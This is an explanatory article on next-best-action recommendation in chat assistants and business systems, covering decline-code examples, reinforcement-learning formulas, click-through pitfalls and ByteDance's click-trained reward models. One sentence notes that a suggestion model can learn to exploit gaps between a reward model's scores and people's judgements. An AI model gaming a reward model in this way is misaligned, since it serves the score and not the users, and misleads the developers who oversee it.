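# Next-best-action recommendation for human-in-the-loop systems: suggesting what a user should ask or do next

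## What is a next-best-action recommendation?

A next-best-action recommendation is a system's suggestion of what a person should do next, based on their situation. Examples include the follow-up questions a chatbot lists under its answer and the replies that software proposes to a support agent. In a human-in-the-loop system, the person decides whether to act on the suggestion, so it can help or do harm only if they follow it.

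Suppose a customer tells a company's assistant that a payment failed. The assistant can show a button reading "Why was my card declined?", "Update my card", or "Talk to a person", or it can show no button. The right choice depends mostly on why the payment failed, which the customer often doesn't know. When a bank refuses a payment, it usually sends back a short decline code that gives the reason. Stripe's guide *A complete list of card decline codes* gives lack of funds or credit, suspected fraud, and mistyped card details as typical reasons. "Update my card" lets the customer correct mistyped details immediately. A customer whose bank suspects fraud probably needs to call the bank, but "Talk to a person" would connect them to the company instead. Lack of funds or credit is the most common reason, at 44% of declines in a study by the payments firm Ethoca that Stripe cites, and the business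 can do little about it. That customer might pay with another card or wait until payday, and if they wait, showing no button would work just as well.

Stripe also publishes a table for businesses that lists a description and "next steps" for each decline code. Looking up the step for a known situation is the most basic form of next-best-action recommendation. It is fairly useful, but businesses don't always see the exact code, and no code records whether the customer has a second card, has already tried it, or is about to give up.

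### From marketing to the chat window

The term comes from marketing. An older technique, the next-product-to-buy model, used a customer's records to predict which kind of product they would buy next, and the firm targeted its offers accordingly. Next-best-action marketing widened the choice from products to any action the firm might take toward the customer. FICO's *Live from InterACT* (2007), a blog post from a conference held by the credit-scoring company, summarises a talk by the marketing author Jeff Zabin under the title "best next action". The talk covered the right individual, channel, time and action. Timing mattered because a seller might do better to wait out the usual gap between a first purchase and its follow-up than to pitch immediately.

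Taylor's December 2008 column *Next Best Action*, written for people who build business software, gives a definition that still holds up well. It describes the approach as taking the most appropriate action each time a firm and a customer interact. That action might be a cross-sell (an offer of a further product), a discount, or "no action at all". Taylor defines the best action as the one that most benefits the company, typically over the long term, while building a relationship that the customer values. This definition puts the company's benefit first. That usually makes no difference, since both sides want the failed payment to go through, but it matters if the payment was for a subscription the customer had been meaning to cancel. "Update my card" is then the best action for the firm but a poor one for the customer.

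Sales were only the beginning. IBM, in a guide to a next-best-action product that draws on its 2012 survey of chief executives, argued that customers tire of repetitive and irrelevant offers, and that the same machinery should serve customer care. Three dropped phone calls in a row could trigger a recommendation, or a bank balance falling below zero, or a third insurance claim within six months. IBM described the machinery as a loop:

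1. An event or a request calls for a decision.
2. The business passes along the context: who the customer is, what happened, through which channel, and which employee is involved.
3. The system adds what it has stored about the customer and runs its decision model.
4. One or more recommendations go back to the employee or the channel that needs them.
5. The system records the result and uses it to tune the model.

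Most systems built since then fit this outline. The fifth step is the hard one because it records what happened after a recommendation, but not what the customer would have done without it.

On support desks and in sales teams, the recommendation goes to an employee, who decides whether to pass it on. The consultancy Bain describes next-best-action models that prescribe what to say to a particular customer, and argues that firms should include such analytics in their playbooks, though they will not replace human judgement. In back-office work, software trained on logs of past cases can predict the step a worker will probably take next. *Prescriptive Business Process Monitoring for Recommending Next Best Actions* (Weinzierl, Dunzer and colleagues, 2020) points out that this step may do little for the result the business cares about. Its technique starts from the likely steps, turns them into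 the best ones for a chosen performance measure, and simulates the process to ensure that the recommended order is allowed. On two real logs, its recommendations could beat plain prediction on that measure. The test used recorded cases, so it did not show whether workers would accept the recommendations. The difference between likely and best steps also matters for the failed payment. If most customers in that position have asked for a person, a system that copies the past will keep suggesting one, even to a customer who mistyped one digit.

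Clinics use a version of next-best-action recommendation called clinical decision support, in which software proposes a test or a dose based on a patient's record and the clinician decides whether to order it. Code editors have long suggested ways to complete the line a programmer is typing.

Researchers applied the idea to conversational assistants somewhat later. *Proactive Suggestion Generation* (Nouri, Sim and colleagues, 2020) studies an assistant that reads out a recipe and may add a tip, such as a substitute for an ingredient. The assistant first decides whether to suggest anything at a given step, because unwanted suggestions distract and annoy people, and only then writes the suggestion. Crowdworkers marked the steps in 2,000 recipes where extra information would help. For each marked step, they wrote the tip, the question they would ask an expert chef and the search query they would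 use. A small neural network was about 89% accurate at predicting which steps they had marked, compared with 55% for a simpler statistical baseline.

The model wrote poor tips. On BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human-written text on a scale up to 100, it scored 0.8 when it was given only the recipe step. It scored 9.8 when it was also given the human's question and search query, which a real assistant would not have before the cook asked. Language models have since made tips easy to write, but when to offer one is still an open question. A crowdworker's guess that a tip would help is weaker evidence than a cook using it.

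### The forms in use in 2026

The most visible form is the suggested question, a prewritten question or request that the user can send with one click. The three buttons in the payment example are suggested questions. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode Follow-Up Questionnaire Style* that Google has long placed follow-up questions in AI Mode, its conversational search. A suggested question is written in the user's voice, so when the user clicks it, the system treats it as something the user said.

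A closing offer is a sentence at the end of a chatbot's answer that proposes what it could do next. TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* describes an example. Its writer asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about heart valve replacement and got a complete answer, followed by an offer to explain several other things, the last being "What famous people have had valve surgery (there are quite a few)". The writer accepted and lost half an hour reading about celebrities. This is only one person's experience, but OpenAI seems to have seen a problem too. On 16 March 2026, it announced an update to the model GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". ChatGPT's mobile app also has a switch that turns follow-up suggestions off. On the web, the TechRadar writer had to type a standing instruction instead,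 which reduced the offers but didn't end them.

Closing offers are harder to study than buttons because researchers have to infer from the user's reply whether the offer had any effect. A user may accept by typing "yes" or "the second one", or by asking for something similar in different words.

Workers see suggested next steps in a side panel or as a draft, such as a reply to send, an article to consult, or a refund to approve. Some code editors predict the programmer's next change anywhere in the file, and the programmer accepts it with a keystroke. Some coding assistants now also predict the user's next instruction and show it in faint text in the empty input box. In both coding cases, the suggestion is a forecast of what the person was about to do anyway. That makes it easy to accept, but also makes it hard to say what the person gained beyond saving a few seconds of typing.

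### Asking, suggesting and acting

A clarifying question is one the system asks to find out what the user wants, while a suggested question is one the user can ask the system. "Which card did you use?" is a clarifying question, and "Why was my card declined?", shown on a button, is a suggested one. Clarifying questions and suggestions often appear together. For example, OpenAI published a sample reply from its older model GPT-5.2 Instant about how far an arrow can fly. The reply ends by asking for the distance, the type of bow and whether the scenario is real or fictional, then offers to build a detailed trajectory model. The questions collect information, while the offer proposes a next step that the user may never have wanted.

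Ready-made answers make it even harder to separate asking from suggesting. The version of AI Mode that Google was testing in late November 2026 asks the user multiple-choice questions. In *The Form Before the Answer*, Ptacek examined 7,313 ChatGPT answers to buying prompts in Germany, the UK and the US in October 2026, and found that 79.4% included a similar form with follow-up questions. Of those forms, 86.5% had every answer already filled in. Ptacek runs Rankscale, which sells brands a tool for tracking how they appear in AI answers, so the figures come from a source with a commercial interest in the subject. If the figures are roughly right, much of what looks like asking is also suggesting, because a shopper who leaves the preselected budget unchanged has accepted a recommendation about how much to spend.

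A suggestion waits for the person to act, whereas with automatic execution the system acts and the person finds out afterwards, if at all. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that chooses among answering from a list of known issues, asking for missing context, and handing the customer to a human agent. These options resemble the ones in the payment example, but here the system takes the step itself. A "Talk to a person" button would be a suggestion, even if it connected the customer to the same agent. Marketing is moving towards automatic execution. BCG's *What Is Next Best Action?* describes marketers setting strategy and choosing the pool of possible offers, while AI assembles and delivers each customer's experience.

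Many products let the user set the boundary between suggesting and acting. Since June 2026, ChatGPT has been able to draft an email that the user can then choose to send. Users can have it ask every time before it uses a connected app, only before it makes changes, or only before it makes important changes. Under the last setting, the system carries out a step it would otherwise only suggest if it classes that step as unimportant.

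In the literature, "human in the loop" can mean either that a person approves each step beforehand or that a person steps in after the AI has acted, which causes some confusion. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, where AI dealt with customer service requests directly and human workers stepped in when something went wrong. Stepping in helped more when an algorithm had flagged a technical failure or when a human had started the escalation. It helped much less when the algorithm had flagged an upset customer, because the customer's mood had already soured by then. The experiment did not compare this arrangement with approval beforehand, so it can't settle which is better, but it does show that a drawback of stepping in afterwards is that some damage is done before the person arrives.

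### Terms from machine learning and testing

A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take or suggest in each situation. For the failed payment, one policy is to show "Update my card" if the card details were wrong and "Why was my card declined?" otherwise. A neural network that maps a whole conversation to a button is also a policy. A *reward* is a number that scores how well things turned out. Here it might be 1 if the payment goes through within a day and 0 if it doesn't.

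*Personalized next-best action recommendation with multi-party interaction learning for automated decision-making* (2021) uses the simplest kind of learned recommender. It describes the customer's state as a list of numbers *s*, predicts a reward *r(s, a)* for every candidate action *a*, and recommends the few actions with the highest predictions. In an invented example, the system predicts a 55% chance of a completed payment after "Update my card", 40% after "Why was my card declined?", 35% after "Talk to a person" and 30% after nothing. If there is room for one button, it shows "Update my card". Some customers would sort the problem out by themselves, so the button raises the chance of payment by only 25 percentage points.

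This treats each suggestion as a single shot, yet the customer who learns why the card was declined is now in a new situation and may want a different button. *Reinforcement learning* deals with such sequences: a system tries actions, observes the rewards and adjusts its policy so as to collect more reward over time. The review *Machine learning in business process management* (2024) covers work from 2021 that set up next-best-action recommendation as a Markov decision process. In that framework the next situation depends, with some element of chance, only on the present situation and the action. The researchers then applied deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run value of each action:

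*Q(s, a)* = expected value of [ *r* + *γ* · max *Q(s′, a′)* ]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in that situation. The discount *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. An explanation that brings no immediate reward can still have a high *Q* if it leads to a payment two steps later. With a person in the loop, the system controls only the suggestion, and *s′* depends on whether the person follows it.

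It is often impractical to wait for a real outcome, such as a payment clearing, or to ask a human judge each time a model in training writes a candidate question. Developers therefore collect human judgements on a sample of outputs, train a *reward model* to reproduce them, and use its scores to train the model that writes the suggestions. That model can learn to exploit cases where the reward model's scores differ from people's judgements.

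Companies have more data on *click-through rate* (CTR), the share of times a suggestion is shown that lead to a click, than on any other measure. If the assistant shows "Why was my card declined?" 10,000 times and customers click it 1,200 times, its CTR is 12%. CTR is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show whether the payment went through. It also can't be calculated when the assistant shows nothing, so a team that judges the assistant by clicks can't credit it for choosing not to make a suggestion.

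An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. Taylor's column recommended a similar method called adaptive control, in which a firm constantly tries new actions on a minority of its customers, so that a bad idea hurts only a few. For the failed payment, a company could show "Update my card" to a random half of the affected customers and no button to the other half, then count completed payments in both groups a day later. The random split makes the comparison fair. Simply comparing customers who clicked the button with those who didn't would be misleading, because those who clicked probably include many who already had another card ready and would have paid without the button.

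## Why is suggesting a next step different from recommending a product?

Product recommenders date from the 1990s, and developers of systems that suggest questions have borrowed heavily from them. *Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most recent systems for writing such questions learn from clicks. How well the borrowed methods work depends on how similar the two problems are.

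### The two problems side by side

A basic product recommender works with a set of users *U* and a set of items *I*. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) defines its task as producing a ranked list of items for a user *u* at time *t*, using the record of interactions between users and items available at that time. The simplest way to do this is to predict one number for every item and put the highest first:

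*p(u, i)* = probability that user *u* clicks on or buys item *i*

Some systems predict the rating that *u* would give *i* instead. Either way, the items exist before the user arrives.

A next-step recommender estimates the long-run value of making a suggestion. The formula for *Q* from reinforcement learning can be written out so that the person has a term of their own:

*Q(s, a)* = Σ *P(h | s, a)* · E[ *r* + *γ* · max *Q(s′, a′)* ]

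Here *s* is all the information the system has about the person and the conversation so far, and *a* is the suggestion. The bracket is still the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The new term, *h*, is what the person then does, which may be the suggested step, a different step or nothing. *P(h | s, a)* is the probability that they do *h* after seeing *a* in situation *s*, and the sum Σ runs over everything they might do. E is the expected value of the bracket, given *s*, *a* and *h*.

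A click predictor estimates roughly one part of this sum, the probability that *h* is the same as *a*. It leaves out what following the suggestion achieves and what people do when they don't follow it.

The options for *a* should include suggesting nothing. *Next Best Action* (Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coupons at the ride-hailing company Lyft, calls this option *a₀* and gives it a cost of zero. A suggestion is worth showing only if *Q(s, a)* is greater than *Q(s, a₀)*.

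| | Basic product recommender | Next-step recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Items in a catalogue | Steps open to the person now, or no suggestion |
| Main input | Past interactions between users and items | The present situation, including the conversation |
| Score | *p(u, i)*, or a predicted rating | *Q(s, a)* |
| Person's part | Picks an item or passes over it | Takes the step, takes another, or does nothing |
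| Success | A click, a purchase or a high rating | A better outcome than without the suggestion |

### When the most-clicked suggestion is the worse one

Suppose the assistant in the payment example has room for one button. Suggestion A is "Why was my card declined?", which customers click 30% of the time and which saves them 1 minute of searching through help pages. Suggestion B is "Update my card", which they click 12% of the time and which saves them 10 minutes on the phone. The expected savings each time the assistant shows the button are:

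- A: 0.30 × 1 minute = 0.3 minutes
- B: 0.12 × 10 minutes = 1.2 minutes

Ranking by clicks puts A first, even though B saves four times as much time on average each time it is shown. B would stay ahead on value unless its click rate fell below 3% or A saved more than 4 minutes per click. A click log contains the click rates, 30% for A and 12% for B, but not the time saved per click, so click data alone would not reveal the mistake.

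The calculation assumes that nobody who clicked would have found the step alone. Customers with an expired card may well look for the card settings unprompted. If more than three quarters of the people who clicked B would have found the step just as quickly without it, B's real saving drops below 0.3 minutes and A becomes the better button. Unlike ranking by clicks, ranking by value therefore requires estimating both what the step achieves and what would have happened without the suggestion.

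### What changes when the item is a step

A product recommender chooses from a list of items, however long, and each item collects a history of clicks. The next steps open to a customer change with every message. For example, once the assistant has explained that a card was declined because the bank suspects fraud, it is useless to suggest "Why was my card declined?" The best suggestion may be a question nobody has asked before, such as "Will my order be held until tomorrow?"

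Earlier systems avoided this problem by choosing suggestions from a fixed list. In *Q&R* (Christakopoulou, Beutel and colleagues, 2018), YouTube asked new and occasional users which topics interested them. The model, trained to predict the topic of the next video a person would watch, chose from a set list of topics. Users selected 77.7% more topics than before. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) notes that search engines' query suggestions, even those from neural models, also depended on a fixed set of candidates, which suits popular searches better than open conversation.

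Timing also matters more for a next step than for a product. A novel recommended on Monday is usually still a reasonable choice on Friday, whereas "Update my card" is useless once the payment has gone through. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, gave 15 professional programmers an assistant that offered unrequested advice on code quality for five days. The programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that arrived at a natural break, just after they had committed a batch of changes. They dismissed 62% of those that arrived mid-task, after they had turned down an edit by the AI. Timing was not the only difference, since the first kind of suggestion offered a review of finished work and the second followed up an edit the programmer had just rejected. The study covered only 229 suggestions, but the pattern is what one would expect.

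If timing matters, the system has to evaluate staying silent as carefully as speaking. The shop assistant in *See, Foresee, Act* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) watches a customer on video and forecasts the result of each option before choosing whether to greet them, ask a question, give information, recommend something or hold back. On 509 test scenes, it agreed with the reference answer 63.7% of the time. Agreement fell to 47.9% when the researchers removed only the forecast for holding back but still let the assistant choose to hold back. Part of that drop may come from the incomplete input. The scenes were mostly synthetic and the reference answers were judgements about what an assistant ought to do, so the test can't show whether real customers preferred to be left alone.

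With many products, the customer is almost done after buying, but a click on "Update my card" only opens a form. The customer still has to find the card, type the number and wait for the bank to approve it, and any of these steps can fail. Sun and colleagues, who work on a shopping assistant at Alibaba, warn that a suggested question may attract clicks even if the assistant can't answer it, its facts are wrong or it adds nothing to what the shopper has already asked. They trained their system to avoid these three faults rather than to attract clicks. In a live comparison with another trained model, it raised orders by 8.5% and the value of goods sold by 12.8%. Orders and sales are much better measures than clicks, but they still measure what the shop gained, not whether shoppers got what they needed.

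A suggested next step is also useful only if the assistant can do its part, whereas a product works regardless of who recommended it. Suggesting "Why was my card declined?" doesn't help if the assistant can't see the decline code. *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (Spaeh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. In a "no workflow" failure, the assistant has no sequence of tools that could produce an answer. In a "no knowledge" failure, it has the tools but the data is missing, as when someone mistypes a year and asks about invoices from 2042.

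Spaeh and colleagues put the same 2,029 questions to two invoice assistants, one of which could run Python code. That assistant could answer 488 of them, and the other could answer 391. Both figures are low partly because the questions came from users of related assistants with different abilities. Still, being able to run Python turned about a hundred questions from bad suggestions into good ones. A shop can look up whether a kettle is in stock before recommending it, but the researchers found it hard for a language model to judge in advance whether the assistant could answer a question. They therefore had the model run each question first and then label the result.

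People often start without a clear goal. A bank customer may think they mistyped a digit when the bank suspects fraud, and the suggestion that best matches their stated goal would then misdirect them. Jannach and Chen (2022), in *Conversational Recommendation*, describe a similar problem for systems that recommend products through dialogue. These systems often have no long-term profile of the user and must work out the user's needs during the conversation, while the user revises the request, asks for reasons or starts over. Jannach and Chen think that finding suitable items for known preferences is probably one of the easier parts.

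A wrong step can also do more damage than an unwanted product in a list, which most people scroll past. A customer who is short of money and follows the suggestion "Pay from another account" may overdraw that account and owe a fee. One who follows "Talk to a person" may wait twenty minutes for an employee who can't change the bank's decision.

Finally, the people involved may disagree about what "best" means, as with the subscription that the customer had been meaning to cancel. A support worker whose manager counts closed cases may prefer whichever button ends the chat. Product recommendations raise the same conflict. In an example from *Recommender Systems* (2023), a traveller using a hotel site wants the best room for the budget, the site earns more commission on some rooms than on others, and every hotel wants its turn in the list. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) recommends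 evaluating a recommender from the standpoint of consumers, providers and the platform.

The Lyft study shows one way to handle such a conflict mathematically. Its objective includes only value to the business, and it treats the rider's interests as limits, such as a cap on how often the company may send a promotion. The method calculates how much long-term value the company gives up for each limit, but managers still decide where to set it.

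### Modelling both parties

Cao and Zhu's *Personalized next-best action recommendation with multi-party interaction learning for automated decision-making* takes the back-and-forth between the two sides as its starting point. They built their model for an Australian government agency that collects debts. The agency acts, the debtor responds, and the agency acts again. At time *t*, the model describes the debtor by three things:

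*Cₜ* = ⟨ *Dₜ*, *Aₜ₋₁*, *Oₜ* ⟩

*Dₜ* holds fairly stable facts about the debtor, *Aₜ₋₁* is the sequence of actions the agency has taken, and *Oₜ* is the sequence of the debtor's responses. A neural network reads both sequences and keeps a separate memory for each. A component called an interaction gate controls how the agency's last action affects the network's reading of the debtor's response to it. Two debtors who owe the same amount can therefore get different recommendations if, for example, one paid after a reminder and the other ignored three reminders.

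A second network then predicts a reward *r_θ(Cₜ, a)* for each action *a* that the agency's policies permit, where *θ* denotes the learned weights of the whole model. The agency's debt collectors rated how effective past actions had been, and Cao and Zhu trained *θ* to bring the predictions close to those ratings.

The data covered 61,361 clients and ten kinds of action between 2012 and 2017. In the tenth of cases that Cao and Zhu's model scored highest, the collectors' average rating was 2.56 times the figure for the agency's existing rules. However, a simpler model that used only the debtor's current state reached 2.11, and the two-party model reached 2.19 before the researchers adjusted its training for rare actions and uneven ratings. These results suggest that using the whole interaction history helps a little, but that most of the gain over the rules came from other sources. Because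 the comparison uses ratings, it doesn't show that debtors paid more.

Cao and Zhu met a problem that matters well beyond debt collection. A few harsh actions nearly always earned high ratings, so without correction the model tended to recommend them for everyone, which mostly broke the agency's own policies. The ratings measured how well an action recovered money, not the hardship it caused the debtor. Cao and Zhu responded by reducing the rewards for actions that came late in a case. This changes which actions the model recommends, but it still gives the debtor's interests no weight of their own.

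### Product recommenders that look ahead

Cao and Zhu claim that systems for recommending the next product or song cannot recommend next-best actions, because these systems have no decision process and don't evaluate what an action leads to. This is true of basic recommenders, but not of the whole field.

*An MDP-Based Recommender System* (Shani, Brafman and Heckerman, 2013) treats selling products as the kind of sequential decision that *Q* describes. The situation *s* is the customer's last few choices, the action is to recommend one item, and the reward is the shop's profit. The customer may accept the item or choose something else, so the outcome depends on a person here too. To avoid starting by trial and error, the paper assumes that recommending an item multiplies its ordinary chance of purchase by a constant greater than 1 and lowers the chance for everything else. In one example,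 a shop can recommend a video recorder with a 0.6 chance of success or a video camera with a 0.5 chance. The shop may do better with the camera because people who buy cameras come back for accessories, which is the same reasoning that favoured B over A.

The best practical evidence comes from Spotify. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) noticed that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. They estimated a *Q* function in three parts: how a listener would immediately respond to a recommendation, how that response would change their relationship with the show, and how much listening would follow over the coming weeks. In an A/B test, listening time from recommendations rose by 81% over 60 days for the affected users.

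Other results also support this, but more weakly, because they rest on estimates from past data. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) found that a recommender trained on the return from a whole session beat ones trained on immediate feedback. At Lyft, Ramachandiran and colleagues estimated that customers would be worth 8% more to the company under a policy designed for long-term reward than under one that maximised immediate reward. The short-term policy spent coupons on riders who had recently stopped using the service, because they showed the largest immediate response, while the long-term policy spent more on new riders, who might form a habit.

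Recommenders also change the people who use them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that any recommendation policy will influence users' preferences to some extent. The two kinds of system are merging. The recommenders in *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) can ask a question, explain a choice, call a tool or put an item in the basket.

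The objection is right that product recommenders can look ahead, but most seem not to. *RecoMind* (2025) describes the traditional approach as a greedy, one-step model, and Maystre and colleagues say that industry almost always trains on short-term measures. Looking ahead also doesn't fix a poor measure of success. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) uses the full sequential framework but sets the reward to 1 if the user accepts a recommendation and 0 otherwise. With that reward and nothing else to separate the two buttons, the system would still pick A.

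### Differences of kind and of degree

Suggesting a next step differs from recommending a product mostly in degree. Timing matters for coupons too, though over weeks rather than minutes. Shoppers are often unsure what they want, some products do serious harm, hotel sites have conflicts of interest, and a click on a podcast doesn't guarantee a good result. These problems are usually greater for next steps, where an error may leave a customer without a working card rather than lose a shop a little revenue. The same mathematics covers both, so a team that suggests next steps can reuse the *Q* function, the limits on how often to intervene and the option of doing nothing.

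Suggesting a next step seems to differ in kind from recommending a product in two ways. First, an assistant can write its candidates instead of selecting them. A newly written question has no click history, and there is no complete list of candidates to rank. Second, the value of a suggested question depends on what the assistant can do after the user clicks it, whereas a recommender can suggest the right product without being able to do what the product does.

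Neither of these applies to every next-best-action system. The debt agency chose among ten actions and Lyft chose whether to offer a coupon, so both worked from a fixed menu of actions they knew they could take. Their methods are closer to a product recommender's than to those of a chatbot that writes three new questions under each answer. The distinction between fixed menus and open conversation is therefore sharper than the one between products and next steps, and the label "next-best action" covers both fixed-menu and conversational systems.

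The long-term value of a suggested next step can be quicker to measure than that of a recommended product, but harder to trace back to the suggestion. A failed payment usually resolves within days, whereas Spotify had to follow its listeners for two months. Maystre and colleagues made the Spotify problem manageable by assuming that the benefit of recommending a podcast shows up as later listening to that same podcast. The benefit of a suggested question, however, can appear outside the chat. A customer who clicks "Why was my card declined?" may then call the bank, clear up the fraud alert and pay through the company's website the next morning, while the assistant's log shows only one click and an abandoned chat.

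## How does a system learn which question to suggest?

Most of these systems learn from clicks, although a click is weak evidence that a suggestion helped, since the user may then abandon the chat. Developers tend to add methods as the data for them becomes available. Before launch, they can retrieve questions from older logs or prompt a language model to write them. Once users have clicked on some suggestions, developers can fine-tune the model on those clicks, train a reward model on them, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gives the suggestions.

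### Retrieving past questions

The oldest method is to look up what other people went on to ask. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese search company Baidu does this. Baidu uses its logs to build a table of each pair of questions asked in the same session and how often the pair occurs. When a user asks a question, the system looks it up in the table and retrieves the questions paired with it. If the exact question isn't there, the system uses the entries closest to it in meaning. For the failed payment, it might find that customers who asked "Why did my payment fail?" often also asked "Can I pay by bank transfer?"

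Learning from logs works only if enough people have asked similar questions before. Min, Huang and colleagues explain in *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025) that systems built on logs do poorly with rare questions and in new products, where there is little history to search. Logs also don't show whether a question helped the person who asked it.

The advantage of a fixed pool of questions is that developers can check it in advance. *Never the Number* (2026) describes a question-answering system whose home page takes its suggestions from a pool of templates. A neural network turns the user's profile and each template into lists of numbers, and the system ranks the templates by how well they match the profile. Since the system can answer every template in the pool, it never suggests a question that it then declines to answer. However, a fixed pool can't offer "Will my order be held until tomorrow?"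 unless someone has written a template for it.

Retrieval also survives inside newer systems. Baidu now passes the retrieved questions to a language model as hints, and the model writes the suggestions.

### Prompting a language model

A language model can suggest questions without any click history, including questions nobody has asked before. Shen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions*, used one to suggest questions in the AI Assistant in Adobe Experience Platform, software that marketing teams use to manage customer data. Adobe had introduced the assistant only that year, so there was too little data to train on. The researchers also wanted the suggestions to show users features they didn't know about.

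Their framework combines what users in general tend to ask next with what this particular user has just asked. Product staff periodically study questions from across the platform and sort them by intent. In the researchers' analysis, 36% of users' next questions were unrelated to the conversation so far, 30% expanded on a related topic, 11% followed up on the answer, and 23% fit none of these groups. The researchers wrote two of these categories, "expansion" and "follow-up", into the prompt. No such system could have predicted the unrelated 36% from the current session alone.

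After each answer, the language model receives the following:

- the user's current question and the assistant's answer
- the user's earlier questions in the same session
- the documents the assistant retrieved in order to answer
- the question categories, with instructions to write at least one question for each

The model writes questions that fit the categories and take their subject from the session. For example, when a user asked "How is profile richness calculated?", the assistant suggested an expansion question about what happens if a company exceeds its profile richness allowance, and a follow-up question about how to monitor it.

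Shen and colleagues evaluated their suggestions on 250 real interactions. Ten annotators who knew the platform compared the new suggestions with a baseline, without knowing which was which. In the baseline, the same model (GPT-3.5) wrote the answer and the suggestions together, without the categories or the user's earlier questions. The annotators found the new suggestions more useful in 35.4% of comparisons, the baseline more useful in 27.8%, and the two equally useful in 35.1%. On helping users discover features, they favoured the new suggestions by 33.4% to 23.2%. On whether the suggestions were valid questions, they rated the two equal in 68.5% of comparisons.

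This advantage is modest, and the annotators disagreed about it. One annotator in a product role found the new suggestions more useful by 57% to 23%, while one engineer preferred the baseline by 50% to 41%. Annotators were told to judge usefulness by how likely they would be to pick one of the suggestions as their next question, so they were predicting clicks for a task they weren't doing themselves. Shen and colleagues left a test with live users for later. The new prompt also differed from the baseline in several ways, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

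### Fine-tuning on clicked suggestions

Once an assistant has users, its developers can learn from what those users click. *From Clicks to Preference* describes how ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok, did this for its assistant Cici. The system shows three suggestions, *s*¹, *s*² and *s*³, after each answer, and the researchers state its objective as a formula:

maximise E[ CTR(*s*¹, *s*², *s*³) ]

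CTR is the probability that the user clicks any of the three suggestions, and E averages it over conversations. The prompt that ByteDance used at launch had a broader definition of success, under which a suggestion succeeded if the resulting answer would settle what the user wanted or extend the conversation in a valuable way. The objective used in the later stages includes neither criterion.

ByteDance used the prompted version mainly to collect clicks for fine-tuning, in which developers continue training a language model on examples of the output they want. A click on one suggestion doesn't show whether the two beside it were any good. At first, ByteDance simply added all three to the training data whenever a user clicked one, which raised the click-through rate by 11.3% over prompting alone.

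In a more careful method, the researchers first trained a large "teacher" model on single suggestions that users had clicked. The teacher then wrote many candidates for each conversation, software removed the near-duplicates, and the researchers grouped the rest in threes. They fine-tuned the faster model that serves Cici's users on 100,000 of the resulting examples. With the best teacher, CTR rose by 24.7%, so cleaning up the examples more than doubled the gain from the same clicks.

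However, fine-tuning can only teach a model to imitate the suggestions people clicked. The training data leaves out the suggestions they ignored, and a click often means only that a suggestion was good enough, even if a better one was possible. If customers click "Talk to a person" because the other two buttons are worse, a fine-tuned model learns to suggest "Talk to a person".

### Training a reward model

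A reward model can learn from the ignored suggestions too. Over seven weeks, ByteDance collected 950,000 pairs, each containing a suggestion that a user clicked and one from the same list that the user ignored.

Users click the first suggestion more often partly because it comes first. If the researchers had used every click, the reward model would have learned to favour whatever the old system put at the top. They therefore kept only the cases in which the user clicked the second or third suggestion, and paired the clicked suggestion with one ranked above it. A user who skips a higher suggestion for a lower one is probably choosing by what the suggestions say. The drawback is that this method discards every case in which the first suggestion really was the best.

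An ordinary reward model, known as a Bradley–Terry model, gives each suggestion a single score and predicts the user's choice from the difference between two scores. But the same customer might click "Update my card" one day and ignore it the next. ByteDance's Gaussian reward model therefore gives each suggestion a bell curve of possible scores, with a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* that represents uncertainty. Writing *w* for the clicked suggestion and *l* for the ignored one, it estimates the probability that the user prefers *w* as:

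*P(w over l)* ≈ sigmoid( (*μ_w* − *μ_l*) / √(1 + (π/8)(*σ_w*² + *σ_l*²)) )

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The top of the fraction measures how much better *w* appears to be, and the bottom grows with the uncertainty about either suggestion, which pulls the probability back towards 50%. If the mean for *w* is higher by 2 and there is no uncertainty, the model predicts that the user will prefer *w* 88% of the time. The prediction falls to 82% if both standard deviations are 1, and to 73% if both are 2.

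Training adjusts *μ* and *σ* to make the choices that users made as probable as possible. But the model could also raise this probability by multiplying every *μ* and *σ* by the same large number, without getting better at telling suggestions apart. In ByteDance's experiments, *σ* grew to about 15 and training became unstable. The researchers prevented this scaling by adding a penalty proportional to *σ*² − 2 ln *σ*, which is smallest when *σ* is 1.

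The finished reward model picked the clicked suggestion 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No model could get close to 100% because users' choices are partly random, and even a weak signal can be useful when averaged over many examples. More seriously, accuracy fell to 59% on suggestions from a newly trained policy, which were unlike those in the training data. Reinforcement learning keeps producing new kinds of suggestion, so the reward model is least reliable where training relies on it most. A larger Bradley–Terry model reached only 60% on the new suggestions. A model that read both suggestions side by side was the most accurate on familiar data, at 69.5%, but the least accurate on the new policy's suggestions, at 56%.

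The Gaussian model's confidence scores still partly reflected the limits of its knowledge. Their average fell from 0.331 to 0.224 on the new policy's suggestions, and within each dataset, predictions with higher confidence were more often right.

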